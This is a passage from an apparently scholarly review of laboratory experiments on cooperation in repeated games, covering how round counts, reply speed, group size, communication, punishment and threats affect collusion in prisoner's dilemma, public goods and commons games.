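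This was not because groups of four had less to gain. The joint optimum pays each of two firms 12.5 per cent more than the Nash equilibrium, but each of four firms 56 per cent more. The temptation to deviate is only moderately larger with four firms. If a deviation would bring a permanent return to Nash, sustaining the optimum requires a continuation probability of at least 0.53 with two firms and 0.61 with four. In a game of 1,200 rounds, a firm that deviates has many rounds of future profit to lose, at least until near the end.

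A more likely obstacle is that four firms find it harder to move together. As in the minimum-effort game, whoever moves first loses money until the others follow, and if two rivals cut output while a third expands, a firm can't easily tell whether the group is moving toward cooperation. Groups of three in Santa Cruz already had this difficulty. In the last 400 rounds, they still needed an average of 90 rounds to return to collusion after a breakdown, more than six times as long as pairs.

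### Three hundred rounds with one partner

Unlike the students in the quantity games, subjects in prisoner's dilemma experiments usually know all the payoffs from the start. In 1965, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah published a study of pairs who played the game hundreds of times. *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Colman, Pulford and Krockow, 2018) cites it as the classic evidence that cooperation eventually recovers from an early decline. If this is right, an experimenter who stopped during the decline would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

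In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) describe this early research in more detail, though they credit the finding of a fall and recovery to a 1976 book by Rapoport, Melvin Guyer and David Gordon. In the 1965 experiments they describe, pairs played 350 rounds, with payoffs that changed every 50 rounds. Both players cooperated in over 60 per cent of rounds with the most favourable payoffs and in under 50 per cent with the least favourable. The 1976 experiment lasted 300 rounds, with payoffs equivalent to those of the 7-5-3-1 game. Cooperation fell at first, then rose modestly, and averaged about 55 per cent.

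The early decline may not be typical. When Colman and colleagues had pairs in Britain play 300 rounds without a break, cooperation did not fall until the last few rounds. They did confirm another of Rapoport and Chammah's findings, that men paired with men cooperate almost twice as often as women paired with women. A sample's mix of men and women could therefore affect its average cooperation rate more than several hundred rounds of play would.

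Averages can also hide what happens within pairs. In experiments in the 1960s, rounds in which only one player cooperated became rarer, and most pairs settled into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in Brussels, where 92 people played 100 rounds with a fixed partner without knowing when the game would end. Thirty mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 mostly mutual defection, and 32 a mixture. Among 96 others who changed partners every round, mutual defection was the most common outcome.

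Much of this sorting took place early. Montero-Porras and colleagues concluded that people mostly spend the first 25 rounds learning the game, and that many then settle into a pattern. But two players tried various moves for 25 rounds, defected together for the next 50, and cooperated in the last 25. Mutual defection at round 75 can therefore still end, although few of the players who had settled into it stopped.

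### Learning to take turns

In some games, players take a long time to reach the best outcome because it is a pattern across rounds that they must first discover. Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues studied such a game in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, in which two drivers each choose between a freeway and a side road. The table lists their points, with the row driver's first.

| | Other driver takes freeway | Other driver takes side road |
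|---|---|---|
| **Take freeway** | 0, 0 | 300, −100 |
| **Take side road** | −100, 300 | −200, −200 |

A driver earns more points on the freeway whatever the other driver does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to take it and earn nothing. In a single round this outcome is also Pareto-efficient, since every alternative leaves at least one driver worse off. But if the drivers take different roads, they earn 200 points in total, so by swapping roads every round they can each average 100.

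Twenty-four pairs played about 300 rounds. In the first 50, most players averaged close to zero points per round. Seventeen pairs eventually learned to take turns and kept doing so, and by rounds 250 to 300 many players were averaging 100 points. If the session had ended after 50 rounds, most players would still have been near the equilibrium.

The experimenters helped the players by telling them that everyone could average 100 points per round with "variable, situation-dependent decisions". This hint made players switch roads 75 per cent more often than in control experiments, so fewer pairs would probably have succeeded without it. The stakes were also low, since 300 rounds of perfect turn-taking earned each player only about 3 euros.

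Pairs usually discovered turn-taking by accident. It can begin only when the drivers happen to swap roads from one round to the next. If they switch independently, in shares r₁ and r₂ of all rounds, they both switch with probability r₁ × r₂. In half of those cases they are on different roads and therefore swap. The expected wait for a swap is

T = 2/(r₁ × r₂)

If both drivers switch in one round out of five, the wait is 50 rounds. If one of them instead switches in one round out of fifty, the wait is 500 rounds, which is longer than the experiment. This explains why some pairs failed, since a driver who almost never leaves the freeway gives the pair little chance to find the pattern.

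Even after a swap, turn-taking may not last. If one driver stays on the freeway while the partner keeps alternating, the driver gains an average of 150 points per round and the partner loses an average of 50. The partner can respond by staying on the freeway too, which returns both to zero points per round. Many pairs swapped roads several times before turn-taking became stable.

For four drivers, two of whom must switch in each direction, the formula becomes T = 2.67/(r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄). If each switches in one round out of five, the wait increases from 50 rounds to about 1,670. New groups of four took longer than pairs, but when two pairs who had already learned to take turns were combined, they always cooperated quickly. Larger groups thus seem to have trouble mainly with discovering the pattern, and less with following it.

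### What fast replies change

In most experiments, a player who defects benefits for at least a full round before the partner can respond. Friedman and Oprea removed this delay. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, with earnings accumulating continuously. They could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw each other's choices immediately. In other sessions, players chose once in each of eight steps over the 60 seconds, or only once for the whole period. A full minute of mutual cooperation paid the same in every version.

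Each student played 32 such games, each with a randomly chosen partner. The table shows the median share of the game in which both players cooperated, over the last 20 games. The columns g and ℓ give the temptation to defect and the loss from cooperating alone, on the rescaled measure.

| g | ℓ | Continuous | Eight steps | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 1.33 | 0.67 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
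| 2 | 4 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Players cooperated more in continuous play with the payoffs least favourable to cooperation than they did over eight steps with the most favourable payoffs. The computer chose each player's first action at random, and pairs that did not start in mutual cooperation typically reached it within three seconds. When one player defected, the other typically defected too in about 0.6 seconds. Nash had expected "a few sallies, to test the opponent's mettle" in long games, and some students defected briefly midway through. Pairs returned to mutual cooperation after 85 per cent of the defections before the last ten seconds.

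The 7-5-3-1 game helps to explain why quick replies matter. Against a partner who plays Grim until the last round and then defects, a player who never defects first earns 4 dollars less than with the best reply, whether the game lasts ten rounds or 100. But over 100 rounds, a player who defects from round 50 on earns 402 dollars, 98 less than with the best reply. As the partner's reply time becomes a smaller part of the game, defecting too late costs relatively little, while defecting too early costs much more. Players then have little reason to try to defect just before their partner does, the behavior that drives unravelling.

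Friedman and Oprea tested this by dividing the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 steps. With two or four steps, the median pair did not cooperate at all. Cooperation rose as the steps became shorter, and with one-second steps it came close to the level seen in continuous time, much as their theory had predicted. They note that fast play might not help in games where players must take turns to reach the joint optimum, because separate rounds may give players a common rhythm that continuous time lacks.

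### Rounds, speed and numbers

The clearest evidence on group size comes from Heidelberg, where pairs and groups of four played the same number of rounds at the same speed. Three of the six pairs sustained the joint optimum, but none of the six groups of four did. With so few groups, the difference could be partly due to chance, but it agrees with the results of the shorter experiments.

The Santa Cruz quantity game shows the effect of practice. From the start, rivals could respond to each other after four seconds, but the students still competed fiercely for the first 50 rounds. Quick replies were therefore not enough to produce cooperation among players who did not know the payoffs and had not yet learned that restricting output together would be profitable.

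Speed is harder to separate from the number of rounds, because dividing a minute into more steps changes both. In the theory, cooperation depends only on the share of the game that passes before a partner can reply, so 60 slow rounds should produce as much cooperation as 60 one-second steps. The 1976 experiment seems to contradict this, since it lasted 300 rounds and produced only about 55 per cent cooperation. But Friedman and Oprea point out that the early subjects played the whole game only once, whereas their own students started again with another partner every minute. To isolate the effect of speed, an experimenter would have to compare 60 slow rounds with 60 fast ones and let both groups replay the game the same number of times.

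## Talking between rounds in public goods and commons games

In the quantity games, none of the Heidelberg groups of four, who played without talking, sustained the joint optimum in 1,200 rounds. In public goods games, groups of four that talk for five minutes before the first round usually start at the joint optimum and stay near it for ten rounds. Game theory predicts that this conversation will change nothing, and researchers still disagree about why it does.

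### Why talk should make no difference

*Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2002) used the standard four-player public goods game with the same return of 0.4, but gave each player 10 experimental dollars per round instead of 20 tokens. Each player earned 16 dollars if all four gave everything, while a player who gave nothing when the other three gave everything earned 22.

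Suppose these players can talk, but nobody enforces their promises. A selfish player would like the other three to give everything, because their 30 dollars would pay that player 12. Promising to give everything too may help persuade them, but keeping the promise would cost the player 6 dollars that round. A selfish player would therefore make the promise whether or not they meant to keep it, so the others learn nothing from it. Even if the others believed it, each of them would still earn more by giving nothing. In a coordination game, by contrast, players who believe the others will make the efficient choice have a good reason to make it too.

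When players know which round is last, backward induction extends the argument to every round. Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, called the strong effect of talk in practice a major theoretical puzzle (*Analyzing Collective Action*, 2009).

### Five minutes of conversation

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Communication and Free-Riding Behavior*, compared public goods groups that could talk with groups that could not. Contributions approached zero over the rounds in the groups that could not talk. The groups that could talk did significantly better, and many contributed everything they had.

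Bochet and colleagues wanted to know which features of a conversation matter. Undergraduates at Brown University played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Some groups could not communicate, some met face to face for five minutes before the first round, and some typed messages in an anonymous chat room before rounds one, four and seven. In a fourth version, players could exchange only numbers. Before each round, they entered a "possible" contribution and could keep changing it as the others' numbers appeared. The experimenters did not allow threats or offers of side payments. Players saw each member's contribution after every round, but the labels changed each time, so nobody could track one person's choices across rounds.

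Four more versions added punishment. After seeing the contributions, a player could pay 25 cents to take a dollar from any other member. A selfish player would never do this in the last round, because it costs money and cannot influence anyone's later choices.

The table shows how much players gave out of 10 dollars, and their efficiency after subtracting the costs of punishment.

| | Groups | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average given | Efficiency |
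|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 12 | 6.29 | 1.94 | 4.75 | 48% |
| Numbers only | 11 | 6.57 | 1.95 | 4.68 | 48% |
| Chat room | 12 | 9.33 | 5.21 | 8.14 | 81% |
| Face to face | 8 | 10.00 | 7.81 | 9.62 | 96% |
| Punishment, silence | 12 | 6.96 | 6.10 | 6.93 | 42% |
| Punishment, numbers only | 11 | 6.43 | 5.84 | 6.72 | 41% |
| Punishment, chat room | 12 | 9.42 | 8.75 | 9.59 | 82% |
| Punishment, face to face | 8 | 10.00 | 8.94 | 9.77 | 96% |

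All 32 players who had met face to face gave everything in each of the first four rounds. In the last round, when giving could no longer encourage others to give, 25 of them still gave everything. The other seven may have been selfish players who had cooperated to keep the rest giving, or they may have expected the rest to stop.

Contributions in these groups, though, started at the joint optimum and fell slightly at the end. When people talk before they play, the conversation brings them to the Pareto outcome from the start, so they don't move there from Nash equilibrium over repeated rounds.

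In the chat groups, contributions fell after each conversation and recovered after the next. They fell from 9.33 in round one to 7.75 in round three, rose to 9.42 after the second chat, fell to 6.92 in round six and rose to 9.00 after the third chat. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some players defected just before a chat because they could use the chat to repair the damage. One player contributed nothing in the round before a chat, then begged the others to believe it had been a typing error.

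Exchanging numbers had no effect on average. Most players used the numbers to try to steer the group toward high contributions, and in some groups this worked. In others, players announced high numbers to mislead their partners, and these groups did worse than the least successful silent groups. The instructions described the numbers as "possible" choices, which probably made it easier to announce one number and contribute another.

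### Sharing a commons

A commons is a resource, such as a fishing ground or a pasture, that many people can use and that each user depletes. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, used a laboratory version to compare talk with punishment. Ostrom (2005) gives the details. Eight players each divided 10 or 25 tokens per round between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and the commons. If the players together put X tokens into the commons, it returned

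23X − 0.25X² cents

which they shared in proportion to the tokens they had put in. At the Nash equilibrium, each player puts in 8 tokens. X is then 64 and the commons returns 448 cents, or 56 for each player. A player with 10 tokens also earns 10 cents from the two left over, for a total of 66 cents. The joint optimum is only 36 tokens, which return 504 cents. Each player then earns about 91 cents.

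Players first made decisions in silence for ten rounds. Before each later round, they sat in a circle and talked, then returned to separate terminals to choose privately. After each round, they learned the group's total but not how much each person had invested.

Ostrom's commons experiments provide some of the clearest laboratory evidence of a move from Nash equilibrium to the joint optimum. She measures a group's gain from using the commons, compared with leaving it alone, as a percentage of the maximum possible gain. The Nash equilibrium scores 39.5 per cent on this scale. When players had 10 tokens each, groups that did not talk scored 37 per cent, close to the equilibrium, while groups that talked scored close to 100 per cent. Players exceeded the agreed amount on only 19 of 368 occasions.

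With 25 tokens each, talk helped less. The table converts Ostrom's scores for these groups to the usual efficiency scale.

| 25 tokens per player | Ostrom's score | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | −3% | −70% |
| Discussion before every round | 62% or 73% | 37% or 55% |
| Fines, no discussion | 39% | −1% |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 75% |
| One discussion, group adopts its own fines | 93% | 88% |
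| One discussion, group adopts no fines | 56% | 27% |

(Ostrom gives both figures for discussion before every round, one in her text and one in a table.)

Ostrom attributes the weaker effect to a greater temptation to defect. In money, however, the temptation was slightly smaller, because the experimenters paid players with 25 tokens only half of their computer earnings. If everyone else keeps to the optimum, a player with 10 tokens gains about 36 cents a round by putting them all into the commons, while a player with 25 gains at most about 31 cents, by putting in about 20. But the player with 25 tokens costs each of the others about 9 cents instead of 6, so a few defectors can spoil an agreement more quickly when players have more tokens.

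The two groups that talked once and adopted no fines broke their agreements 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent in groups that talked before every round. This is weak evidence on how often people need to talk, because it comes from only two groups, whose members also differed in having played before and having decided against fines.

One conversation was enough in the public goods game at Brown, perhaps because the best agreement there, that everyone gives everything, is simple. In the commons game, players have to work out that the group should invest 36 tokens, which is 4.5 each and so can't be split equally in whole tokens. They then have to keep to this agreement while seeing only the group's total.

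Players with unequal endowments can also disagree about how much each should cut back. Steven Hackett, Edella Schlager and James Walker gave four players in each group 24 tokens and the other four 8. In ten rounds without talking, these groups' gains from the commons were close to the equilibrium level, which was 49 per cent of the maximum. Ostrom reports that once they could talk, they put close to the optimal total of 56 tokens into the commons and did about as well as groups with equal endowments.

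### Talk compared with punishment

Punishment raised contributions at Brown from 4.75 to 6.93 dollars per round, but average earnings were no higher than in silence. Players paid to punish, and those they punished lost four times as much. About a fifth of the punishment fell on people who had given more than their group's average. Some players were taking revenge for earlier punishment, and others may have been confused or wanted to finish ahead. A group's highest contributor tended to give 50 cents less in the next round after losing a dollar to punishment.

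Letting players punish each other as well as talk did little for earnings either. Groups that met face to face had almost nothing left to gain. In the chat groups, punishment mostly prevented the drops in giving before each new chat and at the end of the game. It raised average contributions from 8.14 to 9.59 dollars, but the cost of punishing offset the gain in earnings.

The commons results are similar. Fines without discussion raised the groups' score to 39 per cent before costs, but the costs cancelled out the improvement. With one discussion beforehand, the score was 85 per cent, or 69 per cent after costs. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports another experiment, in which the value of each extra contribution varied. Informal agreements increased cooperation there, but punishment did not, with or without talk.

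Punishment works better when its rules change what selfish players want to do. In an experiment that Ostrom describes, Marco Casari and Charles Plott let players pay to inspect one another and keep the fines from anyone who had taken too much. With large enough fines, the Nash equilibrium moved close to the joint optimum. Groups that could not talk earned 94 per cent of the maximum before subtracting the cost of inspections and 77 per cent after.

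### The pooled results

David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis combined 37 experiments on social dilemmas. Talk raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points in single-round games and by about 40 in repeated ones. Bochet and colleagues note that this was the largest effect Sally found for any feature of the experiments.

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, estimated that talking raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation followed a normal distribution, the average person in a group that talked would cooperate more than 84 per cent of people in silent groups do. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Talking also helped more in larger groups, which is encouraging because they have the most trouble reaching the joint optimum in silence, at least in minimum-effort and quantity games.

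Balliet found no significant difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it. That comparison is about when people talk, so it provides little evidence on whether three conversations work better than one. At Brown, players who talked three times in a chat room still gave less than those who had met in person once.

A larger synthesis, *Institutions and cooperation*, covers six decades of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with 229,528 participants. It includes 909 comparisons in which experimenters varied some feature of the game. Of the nine features analyzed, sanctions (including rewards as well as punishments) and communication increased cooperation most. Sanctions can raise cooperation without raising earnings, so this is consistent with the results at Brown.

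### Explaining the game

Talking lets players who understand a game explain it to those who don't. This must help sometimes, since many players misunderstand public goods games. In the chat rooms at Brown, about a quarter of the messages about the experiment discussed the best strategy. But explanation can't account for most of the effect of talking, because telling players outright which choices pay best barely changed contributions.

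An experiment by Jeannette Brosig, Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann supports the same point. Groups that talked face to face or by video conference cooperated much more than silent groups. Groups with only an audio connection cooperated only slightly more than silent groups, even though people can explain a payoff rule well without seeing one another.

Players do need to know the rule, though. Andrew Colman and his colleagues at the University of Leicester studied "minimal social situations", in which each player's payoff depends only on what someone else does. In the two-person version, each player chooses between two buttons without knowing that one rewards their partner and the other penalises them. Suppose both players repeat a choice after a reward and switch after a penalty. If A rewards B in the first round while B penalises A, then A switches and B does not. They now penalise each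 other, so both switch, and they reward each other from the third round on.

Real pairs slowly learned to cooperate over 200 rounds, but larger groups did not. Colman and colleagues then told players in larger groups that their choices affected one another and let them talk, but did not explain the payoffs. These groups rarely learned to cooperate either. Players did not have to give up money to cooperate in this game, so they had no financial temptation to refuse, but they could have agreed to help one another without knowing which button to press.

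### Promises and group identity

If people dislike breaking their word, a promise changes what they want to do, and the argument that talk is worthless no longer applies. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Players in the commons game nearly always kept their agreements when they had 10 tokens each. Most of the Brown students who had met in person gave everything in the last round. The numerical announcements, which committed nobody to anything, had no effect on average. Sally found that talk worked better when experimenters suggested that players could make promises, and he concluded that messages matter only because they can convey promises.

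Talk can probably increase cooperation even when players cannot exchange promises. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) let one member of a group send the others a written message, which could include a promise, but the others could not reply. Their results contradicted the usual view that an exchange of promises is necessary.

Perhaps people cooperate after talking because they begin to think of themselves as a group. Robyn Dawes, Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell tested this in 1988 by varying who benefited from a contribution. Some people talked with their group and then learned that anything they gave would go to a different group. Talking increased giving when the money went to the people they had talked with but not when it went to the other group, so discussion did not simply make people more generous to everyone.

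But it does not separate the effect of group identity from that of promises, because people had made their promises to the group they talked with. Someone who had promised to help those people had no reason to feel bound once the money went elsewhere. To separate the two, an experimenter could let group members chat about something unrelated to the game, which might bring them closer without giving them an agreement to keep.

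### Judging the other players

People may also use conversation to judge whom they can trust. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) separated this effect of talking face to face from two others, feeling closer to the partner and making promises. Talking raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed about 74 per cent of this increase, or 41 points, to people judging how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly.

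This explanation would account for the difference between video and audio in Brosig's experiment if faces reveal more than voices do. It fits less well with the results from the chat rooms at Brown, where players could judge one another only by what they wrote but still reached 81 per cent efficiency.

Chat room players at Brown sat in the same room as their unknown partners, whereas Brosig and her co-authors took great care to keep people apart. Knowing that the others were fellow students a few desks away may have made typed promises more believable. The software may also matter, since members of an email group may read messages in different orders, while everyone in a chat room sees the same conversation. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer found that groups who communicated by email contributed 24 per cent less than those who met in person, compared with 15 per cent less in the Brown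 chat rooms.

Judging whether others are trustworthy is also less useful in a group than with a single partner. A player with one partner can cooperate if that partner seems trustworthy and defect otherwise. In a public goods game, a contribution benefits every member equally, so a player who trusts two partners and distrusts the third cannot treat them differently. The 74 per cent that He and colleagues found may therefore be too high for larger groups.

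### Reproach after a defection

Talking before every round lets players complain about the previous one. In the commons game, they did this freely even though they did not know whom to blame. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to bring a defector back to the agreement.

Complaints should work less well if defectors can blame someone outside the conversation. Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James Walker tested this with the 25-token game, in work that Ostrom summarises. After ten silent rounds, only six of the eight players could talk before each round. In one version, the two outsiders were computers that invested a random number of tokens from 4 to 12. In another, they were people who had to stay within the same limits, and in a third, people who could invest as much as they liked.

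| | Score, rounds 1–10 | Score, rounds 11–25 | Rounds with an agreement | Choices that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight talk | −2% | 73% | 95% | 13% |
| Two computers outside | −9% | 69% | 64% | 15% |
| Two people outside, with limits | 29% | 80% | 98% | 16% |
| Two people outside, no limits | −12% | 6% | 31% | 50% |

Two outsiders who could not join the discussion did little harm if everyone knew the most they could take. When the outsiders had no limit, the six players who could talk seldom reached an agreement, and they broke half of the agreements they did reach. They could not tell whether the outsiders or one of their own had caused a high total, so anyone who broke an agreement could blame the outsiders.

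The unlimited outsiders also gave the six less reason to hold back, because two people could use up whatever the others saved. The experiment does not separate this effect from the loss of effective reproach, and only three groups played the version without limits. *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (Janssen, 2013) provides some independent support, reporting that players in another commons game found it harder to develop effective arrangements by talking when they had less information about one another's actions.

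The face-to-face groups at Brown met only once, before anyone had done anything to complain about, so reproach cannot explain the whole effect of talking. Reproach seems to matter more when an agreement is hard to keep and players have a chance to repair it.

### Crediting talk with a rise over rounds

When cooperation rises after a conversation in the middle of an experiment, the cause may be the interruption rather than the conversation. Andreoni's fixed groups returned to their first-round giving after a surprise restart with no conversation. The chats at Brown also interrupted play, so some of the recovery after each one may be a restart effect. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs silent groups that take a break of the same length at the same point. The Japanese students' experiment had no such groups.

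In the 25-token commons game, groups that did not talk overused the commons badly at first, then gradually moved toward the equilibrium. So some of the improvement in groups that began talking after round ten would probably have happened anyway. But silent practice brought players only as far as the equilibrium, so it does not explain why the groups that talked went well beyond it.

Experimenters should also record what people say. The chat logs at Brown contained promises, encouragement and explanations of the payoffs, though a third of the messages had nothing to do with the game. If contributions rise only in groups where somebody explains the payoffs, learning is a likely cause. If they rise only where everyone makes a promise, commitment is more likely. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because groups that already want to cooperate may also promise more. To isolate the effect of a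 particular kind of message, experimenters have to control who can send it.

Finally, some experiments let players talk and then stop them, which tests whether the effect of talking lasts. Isaac and Walker included groups that had talked earlier but no longer could. Reason, an American magazine, describes a later commons game by Ostrom and her colleagues, in which five players moved figures around a computer screen to harvest tokens that grew back if left alone. Each group played two sets of three four-minute periods. Groups that could talk harvested much more than silent ones, and the improvement lasted after they lost the chance to talk. This suggests that talk did more than let players reproach one another, because otherwise harvests should have fallen once nobody could complain.

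## Talking when an agreement can enforce itself

Promises in the public goods game at Brown gave selfish players no reason to contribute. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, cooperation can be an equilibrium, so two selfish players who trust each other would keep an agreement without anyone enforcing it. Talk only has to make each player confident enough in the other to expect to earn more by cooperating than by always defecting. But in 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that players often have no reason to believe what they hear, even when the agreement is an equilibrium.

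### Aumann's objection

By the same argument, promises are worthless to selfish players in the public goods game. If a defector earns more when the partner cooperates, a player who plans to defect will also say "I intend to cooperate", so the partner learns nothing from the message. The argument doesn't apply to games where a defector earns the same whatever the partner chooses.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested this argument in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* with two coordination games that differ in just this respect, and later added a third. Red is the efficient choice and Blue is the safe one. The table lists a player's own points.

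| | Game I | Game II | Game III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Red | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both choose Blue | 800 | 700 | 900 |
| Player chooses Blue, partner Red | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Player chooses Red, partner Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Game I, a player who intends to choose Blue gets 800 points whatever the partner chooses, and so has nothing to gain by misleading the partner. In Game II, the same player gets 900 points if the partner chooses Red and 700 if not, and so has an incentive to announce Red and then choose Blue.

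The experimenters recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played one of the first two games for ten rounds, with a new partner each round. In half the sessions, players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" and saw their partner's announcement before making their real choices. The average points below are calculated from the outcomes that Clark and colleagues report.

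| | Both chose Red | Choices differed | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game I, silence | 2% | 30% | 684 |
| Game I, announcements | 70% | 13.5% | 886 |
| Game II, silence | 5.5% | 27% | 649 |
| Game II, announcements | 18.5% | 47% | 638 |

Players announced Red about equally often in both games, but they kept their word far more often in Game I. When both partners had announced Red, both chose it 137 of 148 times in Game I and 32 of 130 times in Game II. Announcements made the efficient outcome somewhat more common in Game II, but they also led more people to choose Red when their partner did not and earn nothing, so average earnings fell slightly.

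This is what Aumann's argument predicts, although the games also differ slightly in risk. Red is the better choice only if a player is at least 80 per cent sure that the partner will choose Red in Game I, and 87.5 per cent sure in Game II. People played the two games almost identically in silence, so the extra risk mattered little there. It could matter more once announcements had made players almost confident enough to choose Red. There were only two sessions of each kind, though the 1994 and 1996 sessions gave similar results.

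In Game III, a player who chooses Blue wants the partner to choose Blue too, so nobody has a reason to lie. Honest messages did not lead to the efficient outcome either. Only about half of the announcements were for Red, and most pairs settled on Blue. Clark and colleagues suspect that the extra 100 points from Red were too little to tempt people away from the fairly safe 900 from Blue.

Not all theorists accept Aumann's conclusion. Joseph Farrell found the argument compelling if players decide what to do before they talk, but thought the case less clear if they decide afterwards. He and Matthew Rabin later wrote that they expected talk to help in a stag hunt like Game II.

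### What a minute of chat does to beliefs

Aumann's objection applies to every prisoner's dilemma, because a defector always earns more if the partner cooperates. Yet *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) found that a short chat greatly increased cooperation. In the experiment, 132 students at the University of Potsdam played five repeated games, each with a new partner and a 75 per cent chance of continuing after every round. Two cooperators earned 90 points each per round, and two defectors earned 80 each. A lone defector earned 100, while a lone cooperator earned 70 in one version and nothing in the other. Some students could chat freely with their partner for 60 seconds before the first round of each game, and the others could not chat.

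In the harsher version, two Grim players are each expected to earn 360 points over a repeated game, 20 more than a player who always defects would earn against Grim. Against a partner who always defects, Grim earns 240 points and Always Defect earns 320. Choosing Grim therefore risks losing 80 points to gain 20, and is worthwhile only for a player who is at least 80 per cent sure that the partner will choose it too. When a lone cooperator earns 70 points, the possible loss is only 10, and the required probability falls to one third.

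In the first and last repeated games, Andres asked students how likely their partner was to cooperate in the first round. The table compares their average answers with what students actually did in that round.

| | Basin | Expected cooperation, first game | Expected cooperation, fifth game | Actual cooperation, first game | Actual cooperation, fifth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator earns 70, silence | 0.33 | 55% | 41% | 53% | 53% |
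| Lone cooperator earns 70, chat | 0.33 | 82% | 82% | 90% | 100% |
| Lone cooperator earns 0, silence | 0.80 | 35% | 16% | 36% | 19% |
| Lone cooperator earns 0, chat | 0.80 | 85% | 68% | 87% | 70% |

In the harsher version, silent students began by putting the chance that their partner would cooperate at 35 per cent on average, far below the basin, so playing Grim would earn them about 45 points less than Always Defect over a repeated game. Students who had chatted began at 85 per cent, just above the basin, where Grim would earn 5 points more. They were right to be optimistic, since 87 per cent of their partners cooperated.

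By the fifth repeated game, Grim had lost that small advantage on average. Students who could chat in the harsher version expected 68 per cent of partners to cooperate, and 70 per cent did. Cooperation might have kept falling if the experiment had continued, though a player who can judge each partner from the chat may do better than this average.

Andres predicted that the possible loss from cooperating alone would still affect people's choices after they had talked, unless talking made them completely certain of each other. By the fifth game, every student who could chat cooperated in the milder version, compared with 70 per cent in the harsher one. In the chats, some partners simply agreed to cooperate, but others discussed both choices and brought up risk and trust, which also suggests that some doubt remained.

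The students' stated expectations are weaker evidence than their choices. Students gave them just after choosing and weren't paid for accuracy, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choices. Each condition also had only five to seven independent groups. Still, chat had a large effect on students' choices, starting with their first partner.

Talk worked here and largely failed in Game II, although in both games a player who planned to defect had a reason to claim otherwise. The message format may explain the difference, since the Potsdam students could write whatever they liked for a minute, while those in Manchester could only fill in a blank. But the games differed in other ways too, so a fairer comparison would test both kinds of message in a single game.

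### Threats, promises and a second chance to talk

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, made this comparison with 346 subjects at Case Western Reserve University. Each subject played up to 20 two-round games, changing partners after each one. In both rounds, the partners simultaneously chose a High, Medium or Low price.

In the first round, two players who chose High earned 60 points each, but a player who undercut a partner's High by choosing Medium earned 114. On its own, this round had a single Nash equilibrium, in which both chose Low. The second round was a coordination game in which both could settle on High for 120 points each, Medium for 90 or Low for 30. Players could therefore use the second round to reward or punish each other for their choices in the first.

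| What a player does in the first round | What both play in the second round | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps an agreement to choose High | High | 60 + 120 = 180 |
| Undercuts with Medium | High | 114 + 120 = 234 |
| Undercuts with Medium | Medium | 114 + 90 = 204 |
| Undercuts with Medium | Low | 114 + 30 = 144 |

An agreement to choose High is an equilibrium only if both players expect any cheating to be followed by Low, because with a milder punishment a player would do better by cheating than by keeping the agreement.

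All subjects played the first ten games in silence, and by the tenth only 4 per cent chose High in the first round. From the eleventh game on, some remained silent while others could communicate in one of four ways. One group could only suggest prices for the first round, using a menu. A second group's menu also let them suggest what to do in the second round if the partners did or did not follow the first-round suggestion. A third group could chat freely before the first round, and a fourth could chat before both rounds.

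The menus raised cooperation at first, but cooperation soon collapsed. In the last game, only 12 per cent of players with the fuller menu chose High in the first round. Among players who could chat once, the share choosing High began high, fell until the seventeenth game and then recovered to 72 per cent in the last. The share was higher among those who could chat before both rounds, and it never declined.

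The menu players could have threatened to choose Low, but 90 per cent of their specific threats were to choose Medium, a punishment too weak to deter cheating. In the free chats before the first round, every specific threat was to choose Low. Cooper and Kühn estimate that receiving such a threat reduced a player's probability of cheating by 26 percentage points. Players who sent one were 40 points less likely to cheat, and those who promised to be trustworthy were 19 points less likely. Receiving a promise or a reminder of how much both could gain had no significant effect.

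Aumann's argument helps explain why promises did not persuade the people who received them, because someone planning to cheat would make the same promise. A threat to choose Low works differently, because it gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. But players chose their own messages, so the figures for senders may only show that people who meant to cooperate were more likely to threaten or promise. Threats also cannot explain why chat worked from the start, since only four players received a specific threat in the first two games with chat. Threats became more common later, when cooperation was recovering.

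Talking again after the first round should have undermined this agreement. Once someone has cheated, punishing them with Low leaves each player with 30 points, while High would give each 120. If the players can talk, they should agree to overlook the cheating and choose High, which economists call renegotiation. A player who expects this has no reason to fear punishment and gains by cheating in the first round, so the original agreement fails.

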